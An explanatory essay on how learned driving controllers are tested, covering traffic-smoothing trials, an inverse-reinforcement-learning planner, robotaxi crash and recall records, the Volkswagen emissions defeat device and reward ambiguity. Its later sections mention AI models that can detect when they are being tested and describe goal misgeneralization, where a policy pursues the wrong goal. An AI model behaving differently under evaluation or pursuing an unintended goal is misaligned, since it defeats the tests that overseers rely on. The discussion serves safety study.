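The network's output has 95 per cent of the weight at a gap of 90 metres, 50 per cent at 120 metres and 5 per cent at 150 metres. Since constant acceleration could lead to unreasonable speeds, the engineers also capped the speed at 35 metres per second and added automatic braking. A separate safety controller lowers the commanded speed as the gap closes, to zero if necessary.

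The controller with its added layers then went through five stages.

| Stage | What the controller faced |
|---|---|
| SIL | A simulated car with unfamiliar dynamics, behind a leader that starts and stops abruptly |
| VIL | A real car following a simulated "ghost" car |
| Human relay | Real sensor data on a fast, quiet road, with a person driving |
| Quiet road | Direct control of the car in light traffic |
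| Busy motorway | Direct control in heavy traffic, with a driver ready to switch it off |

The human relay is an unusual and inexpensive addition to the car industry's standard testing stages. A passenger periodically read out the controller's target speed, and the driver tried to match it unless it was unsafe. The controller could therefore run on real sensor data before it had direct control of the car. However, the method cannot test fast reactions, because reading a number aloud takes too long in an emergency.

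Lichtlé and colleagues call their road experiments limited, so the evidence for the fuel savings comes mainly from simulation. The case is more informative about how engineers can repair a learned controller. This one had only three inputs, so engineers could plot what it did and find a region where it behaved badly. They could fix it because they also knew what the controller should do there. A policy that drives from camera images has far too many possible inputs to plot this way.

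The consortium's main test took place in November 2022. A central program estimated traffic conditions on Interstate 24 and sent target speeds to 100 cars, each with its own controller (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*). According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the cars drove in the morning rush hour for five days with human supervision, and the team tried both learned controllers and controllers based on mathematical models. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) calls the test the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic as of 2023.

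The safety checks depended on the make of car. On the Nissans and Cadillacs, the experimental controller could only change the speed and gap settings of the built-in cruise control, much as a driver does with the buttons on the steering wheel, and the manufacturer's safety functions stayed in place. On the Toyotas, the controller requested accelerations directly and had to ignore the car's own acceleration commands, including those from its safety systems. The researchers gained more precise control but had to supply their own safety layer.

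*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such layer for a learned controller designed for this motorway. The layer brakes the car at 3 m/s² if it would reach the vehicle ahead within six seconds. The calculation uses an inflated value for the car's own speed, so two cars travelling at 30 m/s must stay at least 30 metres apart. Another rule makes the car accelerate when the gap grows too large. The reward penalises the network whenever the gap reaches either limit, which discourages it from relying on the overrides.

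In simulation, this controller cut fuel use by over 15 per cent in heavy stop-and-go traffic when it drove 4 per cent of the cars. It also left larger gaps, which reduced the road's capacity, a drawback that the reward did not directly include. When the simulation allowed lane changes, other drivers moved into the gaps and recovered some of that capacity, but the controller then smoothed traffic less.

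It is harder to say how much the learning contributed. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that a hand-written controller on a single Toyota also broke up a stop-and-go wave on the same motorway. In the 100-car test, the system's modular design let the team choose each day's controller using data less than 24 hours old. This flexibility suits research but makes the days harder to compare. Traffic also differs from one morning to the next, and nobody can rerun the same rush hour without the test cars for comparison.

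### A planner with an inferred objective

The exhaust and traffic projects started from rewards written by engineers. Motional, a developer of self-driving cars, instead inferred a reward from human driving, a method called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) presents DriveIRL as the first planner trained with IRL to drive a car in dense city traffic. DriveIRL receives a detailed map and the positions of other road users from separate software, and plans the car's movement over the next few seconds.

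Only part of the planner is learned. A hand-written program proposes 50 to 150 trajectories, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration, and a hand-written safety filter removes the dangerous ones. A neural network scores the rest, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

The network learned to score trajectories from 556 hours of skilled human driving in Las Vegas, cut into scenarios of 11 seconds. Training assumes that a human driver chooses a trajectory τ with probability

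P(τ) = e^r(τ) / (sum of e^r over all the candidates),

where r is the score. If three candidates score 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the candidate closest to what the human actually did more probable.

The engineers still strongly influenced the inferred objective, because they chose the features that the network could use. In 1,000 replayed scenarios, the complete planner collided in 0.1 per cent. When the engineers removed the time-to-collision feature and retrained the network, the collision rate rose to 5.5 per cent. The safety filter also shaped the objective. Normally the engineers discarded unsafe candidates before picking the one that stood for the human's driving. When they skipped this step, the collision rate was 3.6 per cent.

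In use, the filter assumes that every other vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s², and that the car follows the candidate trajectory for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s². It rejects the candidate if the distance to the vehicle ahead would fall below 1.5 metres. If both vehicles are travelling at 10 metres per second, the one ahead stops after about 14 metres, while the car covers 10 metres before braking and 20 while braking. The car therefore needs a gap of about 17 metres, including the 1.5-metre margin, or slightly more because the filter also assumes that braking builds up gradually.

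An engineer can check this rule without understanding the network, which makes it the easiest part of the system to verify. But it protects the car only if its assumptions hold. The filter cannot react to a vehicle that the perception software has missed. In the European proving-ground test, the target brakes at 6 m/s² or more, and the car would then have to brake harder than the filter was designed for.

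Motional tested the planner in replayed recordings, a detailed simulation of the intended route, a private course, and finally on the Las Vegas Strip. The planner collided in 0.3 per cent of 3,000 replays without the filter and 0.1 per cent with it. A standard hand-written model of how drivers follow other cars collided in 0.5 per cent. The other road users in the replays did not react to the car, so some of these collisions might not happen in real traffic. Phan-Minh and colleagues do not describe changes to the planner between stages, so it is unclear what faults, if any, the simulation and the private course caught.

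On the Strip, a trained operator took over when the planner behaved unsafely and in places outside the ODD, such as construction zones and bus stops. Without the filter, the planner drove 8.8 of 11 miles, and the operator took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the rules required it.

These distances are far too short to measure safety. By the formula for failure-free driving, 6.9 miles without an undesired takeover shows with 95 per cent confidence only that such takeovers happen less than once every 2.3 miles. The drives are also weak evidence on whether the filter helped. If it made no difference, there would still be about a 31 per cent chance of both undesired takeovers happening in the drive without it, which was longer. The replays are better evidence for the filter, although the difference there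 is only about six collisions.

The road test shows that a planner with an inferred objective can handle dense traffic for a few miles when hand-written software limits its choices. The oracle was the operator, who could recognise bad driving as it happened. If the operator had objected to a subtler habit, such as leaving gaps that were safe but uncomfortably short, the repair would have been less direct than on the exhaust rig, where Picerno and colleagues could change the weight on nitrogen oxides. Nobody at Motional had set a weight for comfortable gaps, so the engineers would have had to change the features or the training data and then check what else had changed.

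### Safety cases for policies that follow instructions

Some newer driving policies combine perception, planning and language in one network. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and text, including a passenger's instructions, and produces driving actions and an explanation in words. Taking instructions from passengers creates a hazard that conventional driving software does not have, since a passenger may tell the car to reverse while somebody is standing behind it.

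*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes templates for arguing that a vision-language-action (VLA) driving model is safe. According to the paper, earlier safety cases for other learned components, including a pedestrian emergency-braking system, did not deal with instructions. Its example is SimLingo, a research model that drives with a camera in the CARLA simulator.

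The method starts with the kind of hazard analysis that car makers already use. The analysts list what the model should be able to do, such as reach its destination and reject dangerous instructions, and combine this list with nine situations, including changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. For each combination, they ask what could go wrong and how serious it would be. They also include "safe events", which describe what should happen when the model obeys a reasonable instruction, because a model that refused every instruction would avoid dangerous orders but be of little use.

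The analysts put the results into a tree of claims. The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. The claims below it are that the model rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones, and each of these divides into claims about particular situations, such as junctions. The analysts attach evidence from the model's documentation and outputs to the claims at the bottom.

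This structure gives testers a requirement they can check, which an end-to-end policy otherwise lacks. For example, the car must refuse to reverse towards a pedestrian, and testers can write an oracle for that. The requirement applies whether the network learned from demonstrations, preferences or a hand-written reward. The approach covers only behaviour that analysts can label as acceptable or unacceptable in advance, and Yu and colleagues stress that the correct label for an instruction depends heavily on the situation.

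The use of test evidence is the weakest part of the proposal. The study reports no new tests. Its procedure requires analysts to look for suitable evidence for every bottom-level claim, but gives no guidance for cases where the evidence is missing or contradicts the claim. Existing benchmark scores would not solve this problem. The CARLA leaderboard rates models on set routes in varied traffic and weather. A high score supports the claim that a model can reach its destination, but it does not show that the model refuses dangerous instructions unless the routes include such instructions.

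The safety case also states that SimLingo runs in the CARLA simulator, so its top claim does not extend to a real car. Extending it would take a lot of testing. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the model obeys fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous instructions, testers need it to reject all of about 3,000 varied ones. Testing each of the nine situations this way takes about 27,000 instructions. A simulator makes that many tests practical, but engineers would still have to repeat a sample with a real car to find out whether a model that refuses to reverse towards a simulated pedestrian also recognises a real one.

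## What public roads revealed after testing

Once a self-driving car enters service, police write up its crashes, insurers receive claims, and cameras on school buses film it driving past. These records from outside the company can expose failures that the earlier test stages missed, but using them to compare the car fairly with human drivers takes some work.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel and, unlike its competitors, publishes its driverless mileage. On its safety website, Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

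The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for the same counties, excluding motorways. Waymo weights it towards the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the injury figure because people fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes. Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Counting vehicles is fairer because a collision between a Waymo car and a human driver usually involves only one Waymo car. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

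The six largest groups of injury crashes in the benchmark compare as follows.

| Crash type | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published an earlier version of this comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal. The rate of injury crashes at junctions was 96 per cent lower than the benchmark, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 87 to 99 per cent. No crash type was significantly more common than with human drivers.

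The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has checked the result by a different method. For *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), its researchers read the accounts of 736 crashes that self-driving companies had reported, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers (confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent). Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often, but the confidence interval for that figure includes no difference. This smaller, less certain reduction may explain why front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

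The size of the advantage depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, which covers the whole urbanised area and is not adjusted for unreported crashes. Waymo's latest rate there is 0.67, a tenth of the first benchmark and about half of the second. Waymo's rate is lower than both, but the difference between an 80 and a 90 per cent reduction is not very meaningful. Nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample were empty, which also reduces injuries without any improvement in driving.

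*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than for drivers of recent cars. Waymo collaborated on that study, so the IIHS result is more independent, although it still relies on Waymo's mileage.

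### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo groups fatal crashes with serious-injury crashes because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes alone. The 95 per cent reduction in the combined group corresponds to about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. If the benchmark is exact, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 85 to 99 per cent. Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes there over the same distance, and a fleet with the human crash rate would have none about 15 per cent of the time.

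In the IIHS data, human drivers in the study areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in about 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have been in roughly six fatal crashes over its 271.3 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have no fatal crashes over that distance about 1 time in 400, but it would have two or fewer about 1 time in 16, which is too often for two crashes to meet the usual standard of evidence that the fleet is safer. One or two crashes therefore decide the result, and they may have little to do with the robotaxi's driving. In August 2026, for example, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

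Zipper (2026) made the sceptical case in January in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. We still don't know whether they cause fewer deaths, but the evidence on injuries now favours Waymo in the cities where it has driven most. That evidence does not cover other companies or driving in snow, which is rare in those cities.

The crash record also combines many versions of the software, so a new version could be worse than the last for several weeks without visibly changing the total. A fault that makes a car break the law without causing a crash would not appear in the record.

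### A collision that nobody had listed

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but hit her. It stopped, then pulled over towards the kerb with the woman underneath, dragging her about 6 metres.

Cruise explained the failure in a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed the car to pull off the road after side impacts. That response is sensible after a scrape but dangerous when a person is under the car.

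Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, so even at the higher rate they had only about a 40 per cent chance of encountering one. Simulation could have shown the problem much sooner, but only if someone had thought to put a person under the simulated car. This was an unknown hazardous scenario, in the SOTIF standard's terms. Engineers might still have identified it by working backwards from the harm and asking when a stopped car must not move.

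Cruise changed the software in 950 cars so that they would stay in place after such a collision. Its first reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging, the part of the event that revealed the fault, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month, and General Motors later gave up the robotaxi business.

### Known situations that engineers thought they had covered

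On 18 March 2018, a test car from the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, found in 2019 that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It then classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. Its designers had made no provision for pedestrians outside crossings, though they could have known without road testing that people cross elsewhere.

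About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had added a one-second delay before hard braking to prevent false alarms, and at 39 mph a car covers about 17 metres in that time. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The safety driver was supposed to intervene when the car did not brake, but was looking at a phone.

A proving-ground test using a dummy with a bicycle could have exposed the fault, as could a simulation that included the software's changing classifications. A simulation that supplied the pedestrian's true position and type would have missed it, for the same reason that idealised perception hid the small robot car's late detections. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions, removed the delay, left Volvo's braking switched on and put two people in each car. When Uber ran the new software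 on the recorded sensor data, braking began more than four seconds before the original impact.

Waymo's school-bus fault had a different origin, as its cars had previously handled the situation better. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, and stay stopped. Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, but the release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

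The first known event was on 22 September, a few days after Waymo widely installed the release. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated all its cars between 5 and 17 November. In December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles. It reported 12 citations and no collisions.

Software-in-the-loop (SIL) testing was suited to catching this fault, which came from an interaction between two parts of the software. A test of either part alone could have missed it. A closed-loop test would have had to keep the simulated bus stationary long enough for the car to set off again, and Waymo would have had to repeat the test on the new release. The filing does not explain why testing before the release missed the fault.

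Education Week (2026) reported that Austin's school district had documented 23 school bus violations by late January, and that they had continued after the recall update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January. An empty Waymo stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Testing the driving software on its own could not have revealed this, because the wrong answer came from a person. Waymo would have had to test the assistants too, with the same pictures and time they have in real use.

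Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, four of them before the Waymo did. An objective inferred from what most of those drivers did would have rewarded driving past the bus. The bus cameras and the traffic code made it possible to judge the Waymo's behavior without relying on the company or on local driving habits.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The update may still have helped, since the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the inquiry opened almost a year after the fix. But Waymo had not solved the whole problem, as the safety researcher Philip Koopman had already concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. A further violation followed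 on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Waymo told regulators and the press that it had fixed a particular cause, while the school district was counting every bus that a Waymo passed. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

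### A test that the car could recognise

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their official emissions tests because their software detected when they were being tested. In the laboratory, a car drives on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds, and the steering wheel hardly moves. The US Environmental Protection Agency found in September 2015 that the software checked the steering position, speed, running time and air pressure. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emissions controls fully. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

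In a study published in 2014 for the International Council on Clean Transportation, researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They were not looking for cheating, but one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met it in the laboratory. The third car, from another maker, generally stayed within the limit. Volkswagen offered a software update as a repair, but California's regulator tested updated cars and found that their road emissions were still too high. The company then admitted that it had used software to cheat on the tests.

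In this case, more laboratory tests of the same kind would only have produced more passes, whereas a well-chosen simulation could have reproduced the failures at Uber, Cruise and Waymo. Tests have to resemble ordinary use so closely that the system cannot tell them apart. This applies to AI models too, some of which can now detect when they are being tested.

From 2017, the European Union required new models to pass an emissions test on public roads as well as the one on rollers. The car carries portable equipment that measures its emissions for 90 to 120 minutes as it drives through town, countryside and motorway in ordinary traffic. At first it could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Such a trip is much harder for software to recognise than a fixed schedule, but the rules still limit the temperature and altitude of the test, and a manufacturer could weaken the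 emissions controls outside those limits.

A learned controller could produce a similar gap even if nobody intended to cheat. If its training rewards low emissions only on the official schedule, it may not learn to keep them low elsewhere. Picerno and colleagues trained and tested their exhaust controller on the same driving cycle, so their results cannot rule this out.

### Finding faults after release

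The 2022 SOTIF standard calls for monitoring in operation, and American companies must report crashes to NHTSA. The school-bus fault caused no crash, so crash reports alone would not have revealed it. Waymo's own monitoring found the first event. The school district's cameras provided a count that Waymo did not control, which could show that the company was wrong to believe the problem was over.

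National crash data are less useful than they could be. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 reports to 977 separate incidents before they could begin their analysis, and they consider their method of reading every account unsustainable as fleets grow. Companies do not have to report mileage, and without it researchers can compare only the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does. They cannot calculate how often the cars crash. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president warned that the current system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

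Shadow mode can find some faults before new software controls a car. The new version runs on cars in service and receives real sensor data while the old version drives. A program records when the two choose different actions, and engineers review those cases. The old version would have waited at a stopped school bus where the August release chose to drive on.

The scale of Waymo's fleet would have helped. NHTSA (2025) put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that rate, the 12 citations, which came within about seven weeks, amount to one per 1.2 million miles. A week of shadow driving by the whole fleet would therefore have had roughly an 80 per cent chance of including at least one such event, and probably more, since not every violation leads to a citation. Engineers would still have had to notice it among many harmless disagreements.

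Shadow mode is an open-loop test, so other road users do not react to what the new version would have done. After a few seconds, the new version is responding to a situation that its own decisions would never have led to. Shadow mode is therefore good at finding a wrong decision at a particular moment but poor at showing where a series of decisions would lead.

Firms can also limit the conditions a new system faces by widening its operational design domain (ODD) in stages. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. It drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. It added airports later. Waymo (2026) argues that safety held up as conditions changed, citing 86 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in Atlanta.

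A developer can narrow the ODD again when a fault appears. In 2026, Waymo recalled software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Floods are a well-known hazard, and the car's slowing suggests that detection was not the whole problem. Before it had a permanent remedy, Waymo reduced the danger by tightening the weather limits on its service. It also updated its maps, and all the affected cars had both changes by 20 April (NHTSA, 2026).

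A company that owns its fleet can carry out a recall by software update quickly, because nobody has to bring a car to a workshop. Waymo had finished its school-bus update more than three weeks before it filed the recall. Even so, eight weeks passed between the first known event and the last car's update, and the fleet would have driven around 16 million miles in that time. A software update had also delivered the fault to the whole fleet. Installing a release on a few cars first limits the damage, but in this case the first known violation came only after the release was in wide use.

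### Who bears the risk of discovery

Elaine Herzberg and the children boarding buses in Austin had not agreed to take part in a test. Companies gain from what they learn on public roads, while some of the risk falls on people who never ride in their cars, which is a serious objection to treating the road as the last test stage.

Companies can reply that they limit exposure at each step. Even at ten times the human rate of serious crashes, the 74,000 miles of Waymo's first public year in Phoenix would have been expected to produce only about 0.07 such crashes. Waymo also cites a RAND model in which releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. That conclusion depends on the cars already being safer, which is hardest to establish at the beginning. Uber had no comparable evidence in 2018, and it relied on one safety driver,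 who was inattentive, to protect the public.

Small steps also reveal little about rare faults. A hazard that occurs once in ten million miles will almost certainly stay hidden during the first 74,000 miles and appear when many more people are exposed to it. The reply is therefore convincing only if the company cuts exposure again once it finds a fault. Waymo did this for flooded roads. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, and Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. The Waymo that passed the bus on 12 January was driving during the morning pick-up.

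## Testing a policy whose objective was inferred

The traffic code requires a self-driving car to wait for a stopped school bus, but no law fixes exactly how much room the car should leave on an open motorway, so a car maker might infer that from recorded driving. When a program infers the objective, passing a test shows only that the controller did what the program estimated people wanted, whereas with an objective written by engineers, it shows that the controller did what they asked.

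### Why many rewards fit the same driving

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) combines the recordings with a model of the task: the possible situations, the actions, and the probability that an action leads from one situation to another. For any reward function R, let V_E(s) be the total discounted reward that the recorded drivers can expect from situation s onwards, and V*(s) the most that any policy could expect. IRL looks for a reward R for which

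V*(s) − V_E(s) ≤ ε

in every situation s that the recordings cover, where ε is a small number. Under such a reward, nobody could do much better than the recorded drivers did.

Many rewards meet this condition. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because every way of driving then earns the same amount. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes the rewards under which the observed behaviour is exactly optimal as the solutions to a set of linear inequalities. The inequalities usually leave a region of candidate rewards, so an IRL program needs a further rule to pick one.

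Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to each, changes the units but not the best policy. Potential shaping is harmless too. As Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, it replaces the reward r for a step from situation s to situation s′ with

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

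where γ is the discount factor and Φ is a function that assigns a number to each situation.

Suppose a car on cruise control is 10 metres off its desired gap, Φ is minus the size of the error in metres, and γ is 0.9. If the car corrects the error in one step, it earns an extra 0 + 10 = 10 points, then nothing extra after that. If it never corrects the error, it earns an extra −9 + 10 = 1 point at every step, which also adds up to 10 after discounting. The added terms cancel from one step to the next, so every policy that starts from the same situation gains the same total. Shaping therefore never changes which policy is best, whatever the road or the weather.

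The dangerous kind of ambiguity, which Amin and Singh call experimental unidentifiability, occurs when two rewards have the same best behaviour in the recorded conditions but different best behaviour in others.

### One gap, two rules

Suppose a car maker records drivers following other cars at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) with a gap of 50 metres. A reward of −(gap − 50)², which favours a 50-metre gap, fits this behaviour. So does −(gap − 2 × speed)², which favours a 2-second gap. At 25 metres per second the two formulas are identical, so they give the same score to every gap, including gaps that no driver left.

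A controller trained on either reward passes every test stage at this speed. A better tyre model or a real radar would make the test more realistic, but it could not distinguish between the two rules, because both require the same behaviour.

At 35 metres per second (126 km/h), "keep 50 metres" still means a gap of 50 metres, while "keep 2 seconds" means a gap of 70. A single simulated drive at that speed would show the difference, but the engineers would need an oracle to determine which gap is right. Neither estimated reward can serve as the oracle, since each controller gets a perfect score on its own reward.

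More recordings could help. Amin and Singh prove that a small number of environments is enough to remove the experimental ambiguity if an experimenter can choose them freely and observe the same person acting optimally in each. A car maker cannot choose environments so freely, but it can record drivers at 35 metres per second. If they leave a 70-metre gap, the objective "keep 50 metres" no longer fits. The new recordings still show only what drivers did, so what they wanted must still be inferred.

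Skalse and colleagues work out how much the inferred reward can still vary even with unlimited recordings. If drivers behave optimally, the reward in situations they never enter is almost unconstrained. The main requirement is that entering those situations must not be better than what the drivers chose. For example, if drivers could have sped up to 35 metres per second but never did, the reward must not favour doing so, but it can still give almost any score to a 50-metre gap at that speed.

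### Inferring in a simulator and driving on a road

A change in how the car responds can cause the same problem, even if the car meets no new situations. Suppose a braking command on a dry road is equally likely to leave a long gap or a short one. One reward gives both outcomes 0 points, while another gives the long gap +10 and the short gap −10. Both average 0 for this command, so dry-road driving cannot distinguish them. If a wet road raises the probability of a short gap to 0.9, the first reward still averages 0 but the second averages −8.

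Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the probabilities differ between the place where the program learned the reward and the place where the car uses it, a reward that fits the training data perfectly can have any average value. They mention the move from simulation to reality as a common case. In staged testing, a reality gap can therefore undermine the objective as well as the test results.

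The proof allows the reward to depend on the situation that follows each action. Engineers can avoid this problem by making the reward depend only on the current situation and action. "Keep 50 metres" has this form and means the same on a wet road as on a dry one. But a rule in this form can still be wrong, and the restriction may exclude the reward that people actually have.

### A small average error and a large loss

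Arora and Doshi warn that two rewards that differ in only a few situations can lead to very different behaviour. An inferred reward's average error on the recordings may therefore be a poor guide to how the policy will behave.

Suppose the correct rule is "keep 2 seconds", the program inferred "keep 50 metres", and 0.1 per cent of the recordings were made at 35 metres per second. At that speed the drivers leave 70 metres, which the correct reward scores at 0 and the inferred one at −400. Averaged over all the recordings, the error is only 0.4 points, the penalty for a gap that is wrong by about 63 centimetres. But a car that drives at 35 metres per second all day and keeps 50 metres loses 400 points at every step, a thousand times the average error. This loss relative to the best possible policy, measured under the correct reward, is called regret.

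Training searches for high scores, so it can produce high regret even if the roads stay the same. Suppose the estimate overrates driving within 10 metres of a lorry by 50 points, and drivers do this for one second in every 10,000. The average error over their driving is 0.005 points, but a policy trained on the estimate may seek out lorries and stay behind them.

A low error is therefore reassuring only if the trained policy stays in situations that the recordings cover well. Test teams can check this without knowing the right reward, by comparing how much time the policy and the recorded drivers spend in each situation. They would need the right reward to measure the regret itself. Arora and Doshi recommend a regret-based measure for research, where the experimenters often made up the reward and so know it.

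### The right reward and the wrong goal

A policy trained with a correct reward may still learn to pursue a different goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play simple video games with randomly generated levels. In one game, CoinRun, the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the network still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

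The reward had specified the coin correctly, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, just as the two gap rules do at 25 metres per second. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They compare it to the ambiguity in IRL. A controller with an inferred objective is exposed to both problems, because the program may infer the wrong reward from the drivers' behaviour and the policy may then learn the wrong goal from that reward.

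In another game, a network learned to find a yellow line in a maze. The researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, and more tests with yellow lines would not have revealed which it had learned.

Looking inside the system may not reveal its objective either. One part of the CoinRun system chose the actions, and the other estimated how much reward would follow. The estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall passable, the player ran through it in all 114 cases, although the estimated reward was highest just before the wall. An engineer who had inspected only the estimates would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

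When the inferred objective is wrong, improving other parts of the system can make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans using a model of the world. If its reward is biased, a more accurate model helps it pursue the wrong goal more competently. Likewise, a cruise control with better radar and faster brakes would hold a mistaken 50-metre gap more precisely.

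### How many distinguishing cases training needs

The right kind of variety in training helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the network ignored it far less often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines how small that share can be. It calls a level "distinguishing" if a policy pursuing the wrong goal would score badly there on the right one. For the two gap rules, a drive at 35 metres per second is distinguishing and a drive at 25 is not.

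Ordinary training can provably produce a policy with the wrong goal if distinguishing levels are rare enough. Suppose the total reward for a level lies between 0 and 1, and training stops when the policy's average reward is within 0.02 of the best possible. If 1 per cent of the levels are distinguishing, a policy that fails all of them but does as well as possible on the rest loses at most 0.01 on average, so training can stop there.

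In one set of experiments, a simulated mouse had to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top left corner, so a mouse that had only learned to go to the corner would usually find it. Ordinary training on random levels produced this wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a second maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1 per cent was enough. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun therefore can't be relied on in other environments.

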